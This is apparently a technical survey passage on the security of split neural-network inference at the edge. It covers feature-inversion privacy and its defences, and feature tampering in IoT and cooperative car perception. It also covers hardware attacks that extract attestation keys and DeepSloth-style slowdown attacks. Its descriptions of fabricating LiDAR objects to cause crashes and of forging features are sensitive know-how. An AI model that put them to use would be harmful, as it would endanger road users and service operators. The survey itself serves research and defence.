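A network discards detail that it doesn't need, so many designers assume that keeping more layers on the device gives more privacy. *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (Liwang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds this assumption into a system for sharing edge servers among devices. Each task has a leakage limit, measured by the structural similarity (SSIM) between reconstructed and original inputs, and the system considers only splits that stay below it. In the paper's example, a basic search recovered less from the deeper layers of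 a ResNet-18.

The weakness of such a limit is that it depends on the attack used to measure it. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, the late split would have passed a limit of 0.35 under the plain search, but progressive feature optimization scored twice the limit. A limit like this needs retesting whenever a better attack appears.

Liu and colleagues approach the question more fundamentally, through the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the input X after seeing the features Z. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and this remaining uncertainty is H(X|Z). Suppose a doorbell camera can take eight equally likely pictures, showing either of two people in any of four coats. H(X) is 3 bits before the attacker sees the features. If every picture gives different features, H(X|Z) is 0. If the features reveal only the person, four pictures remain possible and H(X|Z) is 2 bits.

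For a network without randomness, the information that the features give about the input is

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(Z)

Later layers can't add information about the input, but they may remove very little of it. Residual networks such as ResNet add each block's input to its output, which helps them preserve detail over many layers.

Liu and colleagues argue that protection comes from a change in what the features represent. Early features describe the individual picture. Later, pictures of the same class cluster together, and the features mainly describe the class. They measure the spread within class c by

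R²_c = average of ‖zᵢ − μ_c‖²

where μ_c is the average of the features for that class. After the change, the remaining uncertainty is at least

H(X|Z) ≥ H(X) − (D/2) · ln(2πe · R²_c/D) − H(Y) − κ

D is the number of features, R²_c is the largest spread among the classes, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class, and κ corrects for rounding. The logarithm gives the result in natural units instead of bits. Halving the spread raises this lower bound by half a bit per feature. A provider can therefore calculate the spread at each layer and place the split where it drops sharply. The bound can be far below the true uncertainty, or even negative, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

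Those experiments trained decoders on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Liu and colleagues considered a mean squared error below 0.02 a good reconstruction.

- In IR-152, a deep residual network, the error stayed below 0.02 up to block 48 and rose abruptly at block 49.
- In VGG19, which has no residual connections, it was 0.066 at depth 30 and 0.137 at depth 39, although the device would send the same number of features at both.
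- In a six-layer vision transformer, the decoder reconstructed pictures accurately even after the last layer.

Depth therefore protects privacy fairly well in VGG19, is nearly useless in the residual networks, and does not protect it in the transformer. Protection in VGG19 begins with about 2.5% of the weights on the device, while the residual networks would need more than 78%, leaving the device with most of the work that the split was supposed to spare it.

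A provider can also tighten the clusters by label smoothing, which trains the network towards, for example, 70% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%. This did not reduce accuracy in their tests. Stronger decoders reduced the error by about 35% at block 40 of IR-152, before the change, but by only about 14% at block 50, after it. FIA-Flow, which uses a pretrained generator, still produced images with recognisable subjects from features at the end of ResNet-50. The two experiments used different pictures and measures, but together they suggest that features after the change hide the exact picture much better than its subject.

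With a face-recognition camera, the private information is the identity of the person in the picture. In the example of the eight doorbell pictures, the server can identify exactly who is at the door even from features that leave 2 of the 3 bits uncertain. No choice of split can prevent this, because the server computes y, which is the person's name.

### Sending fewer features

A device can also send only its largest features and replace the rest with zeros. This saves bandwidth and would seem to reveal less about the input. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* tests this assumption by separating the values of the remaining features from their positions in the list.

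The network was a ResNet-18 that sent the largest 5% of its features. The attacker trained a decoder on similar pictures. The middle columns give the results for TinyImageNet. The last column gives the share of faces from another collection whose reconstructions a face-recognition program matched to the right person out of 211.

| What the device sends | Accuracy | SSIM | Right person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
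| All features | 53.1% | 0.559 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 52.2% | 0.435 | 24.9% |
| Largest 5%, positions only | 49.8% | 0.428 | 24.5% |
| The same values in random positions | 16.2% | 0.145 | 1.1% |

The positions of the strongest features alone reveal almost as much as their positions and values together. Each feature responds to a pattern in part of the picture, so a list of the strongest ones roughly describes the picture. Even when the decoder had never seen photographs of the people in the test, positions alone were enough to identify the right person 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.47% for guessing.

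The saving in bandwidth is much larger than the gain in privacy. If the device keeps a fraction ρ of the features and uses b bits for each value, the cost per original feature is about

H₂(ρ) + ρb

where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the number of bits needed for the positions. With ρ = 0.05 and b = 16, this is 0.29 + 0.80 = 1.09 bits instead of 16. The device sends about a fifteenth of the data, while the SSIM falls by less than a quarter.

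This defence would have passed a standard test in which the attacker searches for an input that matches the positions. On TinyImageNet, that search reached an SSIM of only 0.059, while a decoder trained on just 100 pictures reached 0.173. The search needs a measure of closeness that changes smoothly, but a list of positions changes in jumps. This resembles the gradient masking that made quantized networks look robust.

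Hiding the positions isn't easy either. If the device picks new random positions for every picture, the server can't use the features. If it always sends the same positions, the positions reveal nothing about the picture, but the values still do.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attack somebody tries. A randomized procedure M satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any two neighbouring inputs D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

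Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, no output is more than about 1.1 times as likely for one input as for its neighbour, so the output reveals little about which of the two produced it. With ε = 10, the ratio can reach 22,000. The Laplace mechanism achieves the guarantee by adding random noise of scale Δ/ε to every number it releases, where Δ is the largest total change in those numbers between neighbouring inputs. The server cannot weaken the guarantee by doing further calculations on the noisy numbers.

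The difficulty is deciding what counts as a neighbour. In a database of a million people, neighbours differ in one person's record, which hardly changes an average. A doorbell sends features of a single picture, so hiding that picture completely would require treating every pair of pictures as neighbours. The ResNet-18 in the sparse-feature tests had 8,192 features at the split. If each one lies between 0 and 1, Δ could be as large as 8,192. With that Δ and ε = 1, the noise on each feature would be thousands of times larger than the feature, making the features useless to the server. Reducing the noise scale to 1 would require ε = 8,192, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

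Practical systems must either accept a weaker privacy guarantee or use the privacy budget more efficiently. Wang and colleagues vary the noise added to each filter's output according to how much independent information it contains, so that the server's answers lose less accuracy. They also move the split as the connection's bandwidth changes.

Moderate noise without a meaningful guarantee has to be tested against attacks, and the evidence is discouraging. Ren and colleagues tested a defence that combines Laplace noise with NoPeek, a training method meant to make features less informative about the input. At the first stage of ResNet-50, the share of reconstructions that the classifier recognised fell only from 71.3% to 62.2%.

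### Training the device's layers against inversion

NoPeek on its own did better in tests by Qiu and colleagues, although the settings were different. At the early split, it cut the SSIM of reconstructions by progressive feature optimization from 0.945 to 0.785. DISCO, which suppresses selected groups of features, lowered the SSIM only to 0.922, and Siamese Defense, which trains features to resist inversion, only to 0.929.

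These methods add a privacy penalty to the training objective, much as similarity-unpairing adds a penalty on similar gradients. The network learns to perform its task while revealing as little as possible to a simulated or mathematically modeled attacker. A new attacker may find information that the simulated one missed. The retraining usually happens before the product ships, so it adds no work for the device, but attackers can keep improving their methods throughout the product's lifetime.

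### Computing on encrypted features

With homomorphic encryption, the server does not need to decrypt z. It can add and multiply encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the arithmetic on the originals. If the device sends encrypted versions of 3 and 5, a server with weights 2 and 1 can compute an encrypted 11 without learning the 3, the 5 or the 11. Only the device has the key, as in the cloud-edge-end design of 2026 described earlier.

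Encryption is the strongest protection for the features because it leaves nothing readable to invert. It also hides y from the server if the answer stays encrypted until it reaches the device, which solves the face-recognition problem that no split can. As Liu and colleagues object, encryption leaves the leakage in the features themselves unchanged, but this matters only if somebody obtains the key or the device decrypts the features for a server.

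Cryptographic protocols add computation. Networks also contain steps that aren't additions or multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so designers approximate them or send intermediate results back to the device. The delay could make the protocols impractical for products such as doorbells that recognise visitors. Wang and colleagues considered them too demanding for devices with limited processors.

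The table compares the defences. The rows come from different networks, pictures and attacks, so changes within a row mean more than differences between rows.

| Defence | Effect on reconstruction | Accuracy | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later split in VGG19 | Error rises from below 0.02 to 0.137 | Unchanged | More layers on the device |
| Largest 5% of features | SSIM falls from 0.559 to 0.435 | 53.1% → 52.2% | None; it saves bandwidth |
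| Noise with NoPeek | Recognised subjects fall from 71.3% to 62.2% | – | Retraining, less precise features |
| NoPeek | SSIM falls from 0.945 to 0.785 | – | Retraining |
| Shuffling without position information | SSIM of 0.36–0.39 in ViT-B/16 | 78–81% | Retraining the device's layers |
| The same, trained against a position predictor | SSIM of 0.21–0.29 in ViT-B/16 | 68–72% | Retraining and lost accuracy |
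| Homomorphic encryption | Server sees no readable features | Depends on the approximations | Heavy computation |

Of the measures that add little overhead, splitting the network at a later layer protects inputs best in networks like VGG19, but most current networks have residual connections or are transformers. For those, a provider has to choose between modest protection and a considerable loss of speed or accuracy.

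### Sending the whole input to trusted hardware

A provider can restrict what the server can do with the input instead of disguising it. The device encrypts x so that only a trusted execution environment in the cloud can read it. The network runs there at nearly full precision and loses no accuracy. This environment has to keep secrets from the company that owns the machine, rather than from the device's owner as it would on a phone.

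The device uses remote attestation to verify the server before sending it a request. When the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key built into the processor. The device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of trusted software. It encrypts its request with a key that the attested server holds only after both checks pass.

Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones. According to Apple, the phone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, where outside researchers can examine it. The servers delete the user's data after answering, and Apple's staff have no privileged way to look at a request in progress. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised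 server. This approach differs markedly from that of NeuralHash, whose second model outsiders could never inspect.

Attestation shows which software a server runs, but not whether someone has opened the case. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks from 2025, used a small circuit board inserted between the processor and its memory. These processors encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted pattern. WireTap and TEE.fail used these repetitions to recover the secret keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one, and devices will send their data to it. Battering RAM instead redirected the processor to encrypted data that the attacker had chosen.

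The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the others. TEE.fail worked on recent Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory, and keys stolen with it also undermined attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics processors. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections. None of the three attacks targeted Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips.

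These attacks require access to the machine, so an eavesdropper cannot use them, and they are risky for a lone employee in a guarded data centre. But the data centre's operator can carry them out without hurry. An edge server in a factory or beside a road is even easier to reach, so there is less reason to rely on trusted hardware there.

Sending features instead of the whole picture into the protected environment would add a second, but often weak, barrier. If the attacker gets past the hardware protection and the network is split early, the features reveal nearly as much as the picture. The combination makes sense mainly when the device can run enough of the network's layers that the features represent the picture's class rather than the picture itself.

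## Altering the features that devices and vehicles send

In split inference, a server can try to reconstruct a private picture from the features a device sends. The device, or someone on the link, can also send the server false features. The server then gives a wrong answer even though nobody altered the picture, so checking the picture doesn't reveal the attack. Cars that share sensor data face the same problem, since a false message could make another car brake for a nonexistent vehicle or drive into a real one.

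### Features that no picture could produce

An ordinary adversarial example changes the picture before the device's layers f process it, so the server's layers g compute g(f(x + δ)). A feature attack makes the change afterwards:

y′ = g(f(x) + δ)

A detector such as RobustEdge or a filter such as Feature Squeezing misses this attack because it checks the input picture x, which is ordinary. The server can't compare the features with the picture because it never receives the picture. Adversarial training on altered pictures prepares the server's part of the model, g, only for features that some slightly altered picture would produce, and the attacker can send features that no such picture would produce.

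Suppose again that f computes the sum and the difference of two pixels, and that no pixel can be below 0. The picture (0.35, 0.05) has the features (0.4, 0.3). An attacker who changes each feature by 0.1 can send (0.3, 0.4). No picture has these features, because its second pixel would have to be −0.05.

Real networks leave the attacker much more room. In one split tested in *AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy, 2025), the device turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-100 picture into 401,408 features. The features of real pictures can fill only a thin slice of that space, so almost any small change to them gives features that no real picture would produce.

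A limit on pixel changes is meant to keep an altered image looking like the original, but people don't look at features, so a limit on feature changes is usually meant to keep an automatic check from noticing them. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, allow each feature to change by at most 0.1. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, only keep each feature within its normal range. They argue that a tighter limit is unnecessary because features have no obvious spatial meaning that a check could test.

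### Replacing a picture's features on the way to the server

The attacker in *AdVAR-DNN* sits between a device and a server that exchange unencrypted features, and doesn't know the network, where it is split or the original picture. They record features and sort them by network and layer, which is possible because different layers produce clearly different numbers. They then train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a list of features into a short code (32 numbers in one example) and the other expands the code back into a list of features.

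To attack, they compress the current picture's features into a code c₀, take the code c₁ of another recorded picture, and blend the two:

c = (1 − α) · c₀ + α · c₁

They expand c and send the result to the server, which receives a reconstruction of the original features if α is 0 and of the other picture's features if α is 1. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-100 for some of the 12 splits tested.

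| Network and split | No interference | α = 0 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 78.0% | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 78.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG19, layer 16 | 82.2% | 50.1% | 42.5% |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 69.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |

For AlexNet and MobileNet, much of the damage occurs at α = 0, before the attacker aims for a wrong answer, because the autoencoder garbles the features. VGG19 split at layer 20 demonstrates the attack best, because reconstruction alone lowers accuracy by only 4 points, while at α = 1 the server is always wrong, with an average confidence of about 99%. Accuracy was higher than expected at layer 16, and the reason is unexplained. If the other picture's features had fully replaced the original ones, accuracy should have been near 1%, as it was at the other 11 splits.

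At α = 1, the attacker hardly needs an autoencoder, because they could resend the recorded features of another picture unchanged. With 100 equally common classes, a randomly chosen picture would belong to the right class only 1% of the time. The replayed features would also be harder to detect than a reconstruction because they are genuine. The autoencoder is useful mainly for partial blends, and it needs fairly little data to produce them. The server's confidence in its wrong answers levelled off after about 2,000 recordings, which a camera sending one picture a second would supply in 33 minutes.

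Yousefi and colleagues assume an unencrypted link because small devices have little energy and computing power to spare for encryption. That is a good argument against homomorphic encryption, but preventing changes on the link requires only a message authentication code, which takes much less computation. The device uses a secret key it shares with the server to compute a short tag from the features and a message number. The server recomputes the tag and compares the two. Changing even one feature makes the tags differ, and the message number lets the server detect a replay. A device that can run half of VGG19 can very probably compute these tags too, and they would stop an attacker who has access only to the link.

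A compromised device has the key, though, so its false messages carry valid tags. In an earlier paper from the same research group, *Intent-driven Data Falsification Attack on Collaborative IoT-Edge Environments*, Yousefi, Bhattacharjee and Debroy (2024) simulated drones that report their energy use to an edge server. The server gives more computing help to drones that have used more of their battery. Compromised drones overstated one number, their energy use. In one test, the server judged them critically low on power in the 18th reporting period instead of the 26th. The compromised drones increased their energy savings by up to 50%, and attacks meant to make honest drones miss their deadlines succeeded up to 61% of the time.

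### Telling an attack from noise

If the sender may be dishonest, the server has to check the features themselves. Yousefi and Debroy (2026) built a detector against *AdVAR-DNN* in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*. They assume an attacker who can read and replace features but can't see the detector or learn its verdicts. The detector runs on the edge server before the remaining layers, so the server doesn't waste time on forged input.

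The detector uses its own autoencoder, trained during an initial period assumed to be free of attacks. For each message, it measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the features and how far their code is from the usual codes. Without noise, a simple version based on these two measures caught 94.5% of attacks on VGG19 and raised false alarms on 0.4% of legitimate messages. With noise, it caught 95.8%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 30.1%.

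The noise in these tests comes in bursts that hit a few features very hard, whereas the attack changes features throughout the list. The detector therefore adds two measures that a few extreme values can't shift much. One is the median of the reconstruction errors. The other is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of an error from that median. Take two messages with five features each:

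| | Errors | Sum of squares | Median | MAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, with one noise spike | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 5.0 | 25.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Forged | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 2.0, 2.6 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The sums of squares are almost equal, but the medians differ by a factor of ten. A classifier trained only on legitimate messages (a one-class support vector machine) learns a boundary around their usual values on all four measures, and the server blocks any message outside it.

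The next table shows the results for VGG19 split at layer 20 under a strong attack (α = 0.8). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of legitimate messages let through, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Noise | Change in the classifier's own accuracy | Balanced accuracy, unaware of noise | Balanced accuracy, noise-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | −0.2 points | 51.1% | 84.5% |
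| Severe | −0.6 points | 49.7% | 72.9% |
| Extreme | −8.3 points | 50.1% | 54.2% |

The noise-aware detector is a clear improvement, but it still makes many errors. A balanced accuracy of 84.5% means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 31 percentage points, for example 15% of attacks missed and 16% of honest messages blocked. The other published scores can't be used to separate the two rates, because some are impossible with the stated mix of 1,200 attacks and 2,800 honest messages. Severe noise barely affects the classifier but raises the detector's combined error rates to 54 points, so the detector would often block messages that the server could have classified correctly.

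Detection works much better when the network is split earlier. With severe noise, balanced accuracy was 98% to 99% at layers 12, 16 and 18, where the attacker's autoencoder produces cruder forgeries. But earlier splits tend to reveal more of the user's picture, so a provider may have to trade privacy against protection from tampering.

Nobody has tested the detector against an attack designed to keep the four measures normal, or against replayed genuine features, which should look normal on all four. The noise may also be unrealistic for many products, because ordinary digital links use error-correcting codes and checksums to repair or discard damaged data. A message authentication code would reject any damaged data that remained.

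Each check took 6.5 to 47 milliseconds on a server with a graphics processor. If a camera sends 30 pictures a second, the server has 33 milliseconds for each, so the slowest checks, which are those on the large features of early splits, would fall behind unless the server ran several at once.

### Sharing what cars see

In cooperative perception, cars broadcast what their sensors record, and each car combines the messages into a single view. A car at a junction can then detect what is behind a parked lorry if a car on the other side can see it. Most of the research uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Cars can share raw LiDAR points, intermediate features, or boxes that mark detected objects. Features need less bandwidth than raw points and give more accurate results than boxes. A roadside edge server can also be one of the senders.

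Tu and colleagues tested what one dishonest car can do by altering its features. If mᵢ is the message from car i and G combines the messages, the attacker looks for a change δ that does the most damage to

Z = G(m₁, …, mᵢ + δ, …, m_N) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1

The table gives the average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the system misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. One of the vehicles is always the attacker.

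| Vehicles | No attack | Attack | Attack, combining by median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

Random noise of the same size as the attacker's changes had no effect. The attack weakens as more honest cars join, because the system averages the messages. Using the median instead of the mean weakens it further. If three honest cars report 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for a feature and the attacker reports 2.0, the mean is 0.73 and the median is 0.35. But the median also ignores useful information when only one car sees something, and without an attack it lowered the score for six vehicles from 92.9 to 90.8. Several attackers are harder to counteract. When three of six vehicles planned their changes together, the score fell to 35.1.

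Adversarial training worked unusually well here. Tu and colleagues trained the network on altered messages, which raised its score under attack with four vehicles from 52.3 to 90.0 without lowering its score on unaltered messages. When three attackers were present, a network trained against one attacker scored 75.3, and a network trained against three scored 88.5. These results apply to changes of at most 0.1, and an attacker who controls a car has no reason to stay within that limit.

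Attackers without the target's model did badly, because networks rarely arrange their features in the same way. Attacks computed on a separately trained substitute network lowered the two-vehicle score only from 82.2 to 81.3. The score fell to 72.5 after the attacker intercepted messages and trained the substitute to produce similar ones. Needing the target's model hinders outsiders more than participants, since every participating car has the model installed.

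### Inventing or removing an object at a chosen place

The attack by Tu and colleagues causes errors throughout the scene. When Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues repeated it, it added an average of 56 false objects to each LiDAR frame, some of them off the road. When aimed at a particular place, it succeeded in only 22% of attempts to add an object and 14% of attempts to remove one. It also needed the other cars' data from the same frame, which a real attacker doesn't receive in time.

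Their own attacks fit within the LiDAR's 100-millisecond cycle. The attacker prepares the false data from the previous frame, then shifts it to where the target will be in the next frame. Preparing an attack on features takes 89 milliseconds on average, so the false message goes out without a suspicious delay.

If cars share raw LiDAR points, the attacker can fake a car by placing a computer model of one at the chosen spot and calculating where the laser beams would have hit it, so that the false points obey the geometry of a real LiDAR. Removing a real car is harder. Replacing its points with points on the road succeeded only 5% of the time, because honest cars still reported the real ones. The attacker instead covers the real car with false points that outline an odd shape, found by trial and error, that the detector doesn't recognise as an object.

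If cars share features, the attacker starts from the features of such a falsified scene and improves them with one PGD step per frame. The attacker alters only the features for a 5-by-5-metre square around the target, which leaves the rest of the victim's view almost unchanged.

Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks in 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with three to five cars in each.

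| What the cars share | Inventing an object | Removing an object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The figures for invented objects are somewhat inflated because they count any box that overlaps the chosen place at all, while a removal counts only if no box remains there. Sharing finished boxes makes removal almost impossible, since the attacker can't delete a box that an honest car has reported, but it makes inventing objects trivial.

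The researchers also drove three cars with LiDAR around MCity, a mock town for vehicle tests at the University of Michigan, and recorded eight dangerous situations. They then applied the attacks to the recordings and fed the results to Baidu's Apollo driving software, so no car was attacked while moving. In one recording, the victim is turning right at a green light while the attacker waits on another road. By altering raw data, the attacker made a false car cross the victim's path in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. By altering features, the attacker put a false obstacle directly in front of the victim in 92% of frames.

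In another scenario, the victim pulls out of a parking space as a car approaches from behind. The raw-data attack hid the approaching car for the first 45 frames and failed in the last five, which was too late to prevent the collision that Apollo reported.

### Checking a message against what others see

Cars can't share a secret key with every other car they meet, so vehicle standards use digital signatures. An authority issues each car a certificate, the car signs its messages with a private key, and receivers check the signature with the public key in the certificate. A car that receives ten messages a second from each of four neighbours has 25 milliseconds to check each one, which should be ample. Signatures stop outsiders from forging or altering messages, but they don't stop a compromised car from falsifying its data before signing it. The signature could later help an authority identify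 and exclude that car.

Checking whether the data obey physical laws stops helping once the attacker learns the rules. One existing detector, CARLO, looks for laser beams that seem to have passed through solid objects. It caught 77.7% of the raw-data attacks, with 3.9% false alarms, but only 63.8%, with 14.7% false alarms, when the attacker allowed fewer such beams. When the attacker allowed none, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

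Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues instead compare maps from different cars. In their system, Collaborative Anomaly Detection, each car divides the road into free, occupied and unknown areas and broadcasts this map of about 10 kilobytes. Every receiver merges the maps and compares them with the detected objects. A detected car in an area that others report as free is probably false, and an occupied area without a detected object suggests that somebody has removed one from the detections. The attacker can also send a false map, but can't change the maps that honest cars send.

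The abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false alarms. In the detailed results, detection rates for the attacks on raw data and features are lower, at 81% to 84%, with false-alarm rates of 2.0% to 5.6%. In the MCity recordings, the system raised an alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 21 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs about 14 metres to stop in an emergency on a dry road, which leaves roughly half a second to react.

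At least one honest car has to see the place in question. In the simulations, maps from honest cars covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres, but an empty country road might have no honest third car, leaving the victim with only its own map. With raw data, that map alone revealed 72% of false objects and 24% of missing ones, including ordinary perception errors, compared with 81% and 38% for the merged maps. The system can also detect that two cars disagree without identifying which one is wrong. A majority vote could identify the wrong one if most nearby cars are honest.

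Cars record their frames at slightly different moments, so the maps have to allow for movement. When the researchers delayed half the frames by 100 milliseconds, the system found 60% of false objects and 40% of missing ones. Without its correction for movement, it would have found 35% and 15%. Pedestrians are harder to check than cars because they take up so little space that small map errors look like attacks. The false-alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars.

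On the computer used in the tests, the whole check takes 92 of the 100 milliseconds before the next frame, so a delay of more than 8 milliseconds would make the alarm late, though faster hardware would help. Attackers may be able to cause such delays. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), which studies cooperative perception among vehicles with different models, cites a latency attack on shared perception called CP-FREEZER.

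*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that shifts the apparent position and direction of objects in real time while avoiding anomaly detection. The attack predicts how traffic will develop and plans a sequence of false messages that leads to unsafe driving. The paper also proposes a defence that examines individual objects and is better at detecting small local changes. Its results suggest that developers should judge a defence by whether the car still drives safely, because a few well-timed, undetected changes can make driving unsafe even when the average detection rate is high.

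## Attacks on the decision whether to compute locally or in the cloud

An attacker can also make the system slower and use more resources without changing its answers. If the attacker makes easy inputs look hard, the device sends them to a server and loses the time and resources that local computing would have saved.

### Early exits

An early-exit network is one way to sort easy inputs from hard ones. It has extra classifiers, called exits, after some of its layers. Each exit computes a probability for every class. If the highest probability passes a threshold, the network stops and returns that class. Otherwise, it continues to the next layers. A developer can install the layers up to the first exit on the device and the rest on a server, so that the device sends features only for inputs that fail the first threshold.

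An attack that forces every input to the cloud slows a service more if the service normally finishes more inputs on the device. Suppose 80% of inputs finish on the device in 20 milliseconds and the other 20% take 150 milliseconds through the cloud. The mean is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 150 = 46 milliseconds, and the attack raises it to 150 milliseconds, about 3.3 times as long. If only 20% of inputs finished on the device, the mean would be 124 milliseconds before the attack, which would then add only about a fifth.

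Someone who controls the device can skip the threshold and send every input to the server. Altered inputs are useful to an attacker who supplies an image or text but doesn't control the software that processes it.

### DeepSloth

*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of slowdown attacks on early-exit networks. It first tested existing attacks designed to cause a wrong answer, and found that they often made the networks faster. If the first exit classifies an altered image of a dog as a cat with 95% confidence, that confidence still passes the threshold and the network stops there.

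Their own attack, DeepSloth, pushes every exit towards equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes, each would get 10%, far below any sensible threshold. DeepSloth looks for a change δ to the image x that solves

minimize Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x + δ), u) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where Fᵢ(x + δ) is the list of probabilities at exit i, u is a list that gives every class the same probability, and the loss L is smallest when the two lists agree. The attack uses PGD steps and changes each pixel value by at most about 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

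Hong and colleagues score the exits by their "efficacy", roughly the average share of the full computation they save. If half the inputs stop after 20% of the computation and the rest run to the end, the efficacy is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for MSDNet, a network designed around early exits, and for two standard networks with exits added.

| Network | Efficacy | Accuracy |
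| --- | --- | --- |
| MSDNet | 0.89 → 0.06 | 85% → 17% |
| VGG-16 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 88% → 13% |
| MobileNet | 0.83 → 0.01 | 87% → 12% |

Accuracy collapses because the top class is almost arbitrary when all the probabilities are nearly equal. To stay unnoticed, an attacker can choose a target that gives the correct class a slightly higher probability. On VGG-16, this version of the attack kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02, so the operator would still see mostly correct answers but would receive a much larger bill.

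The researchers also split MSDNet between a device and a cloud server at its first exit, assuming that a round trip to the cloud takes 11 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, the device normally sent 5% of pictures to the cloud, for an average network delay of about 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96%, and the delay rose about twentyfold, to about 11 milliseconds. On TinyImageNet, the device already sent 67% of pictures without the attack, so the delay rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds. These figures leave out computing time, so the total delay would grow by a smaller factor. According to the paper's abstract, the attack amplifies latency 1.5 to 5 times, but that is the ratio of the added delay to the 2 milliseconds that the attacker's graphics processor spends altering each picture.

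DeepSloth is much weaker when the attacker has no access to the target network. Adversarial images crafted on an MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63. A single perturbation, computed with full knowledge of VGG-16 but applied to every image, lowered it to 0.62.

### Why adversarial training did not solve it

Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 on images altered by PGD, by DeepSloth, or by both. The last column gives the accuracy against a version of PGD designed to cause errors at all exits at once.

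| Training | Efficacy, unaltered | Efficacy, DeepSloth | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, PGD on all exits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% | 10% |
| On PGD | 0.61 | 0.33 | 72% | 23% |
| On DeepSloth | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% | 14% |
| On both | 0.61 | 0.33 | 73% | 23% |

Adversarial training with PGD protected the network's accuracy far better than the savings from its early exits. Under DeepSloth, the trained network was still 70% accurate but lost more than half of the original saving. Forcing an input to a higher tier is easier than causing a wrong answer, since with a threshold of 0.9, an attacker only needs to lower the top probability from 0.93 to 0.89. The training also made the network use its early exits less on ordinary images, so the operator would lose some of the savings even without an attack.

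Training on DeepSloth pictures preserved more of the saving but protected much less against wrong answers, and combining it with PGD training worked no better than PGD training alone. All three versions lost 16 or 17 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### How extra requests delay everybody else

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked a service that runs two separate networks, a small one on the device and a large one in the cloud. The device subtracts its second-highest probability from its highest and sends the picture to the cloud if the difference is below 0.72. For example, a picture with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 stays on the device, while one with 0.60 and 0.30 is sent to the cloud.

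On CIFAR-100, the device normally sent 46.3% of pictures to the cloud. PGD aimed at this difference raised the share to 99.9%, and even a change of one brightness level per pixel value was enough. An attacker who knew only whether each picture had gone to the cloud reached 88.5% by trying up to 30 random patterns per picture. Gu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn this from response times, because the cloud network takes 27.4 milliseconds and the device's network takes 1.3, but they didn't test it over a real connection.

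The attack only about doubles the computing time per request, but it can delay other users much more because they share the cloud server. If requests arrive at random and the queue has no limit, a standard formula gives the average wait as

W = ρ / (μ(1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and ρ is the fraction of that capacity in use. With μ = 36.5, the wait is 47 milliseconds at 63% of capacity and 364 milliseconds at 93%.

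Gu and colleagues simulated a server that could hold 64 requests and devices that received a total of 50 pictures a second. When attackers supplied half of those pictures, the server's load rose from 63% to 100% of capacity, and the 99th-percentile delay for honest cloud requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. That is close to the 1,754 milliseconds the server needs to process 64 requests at 27.4 milliseconds each, so the queue was almost always full.

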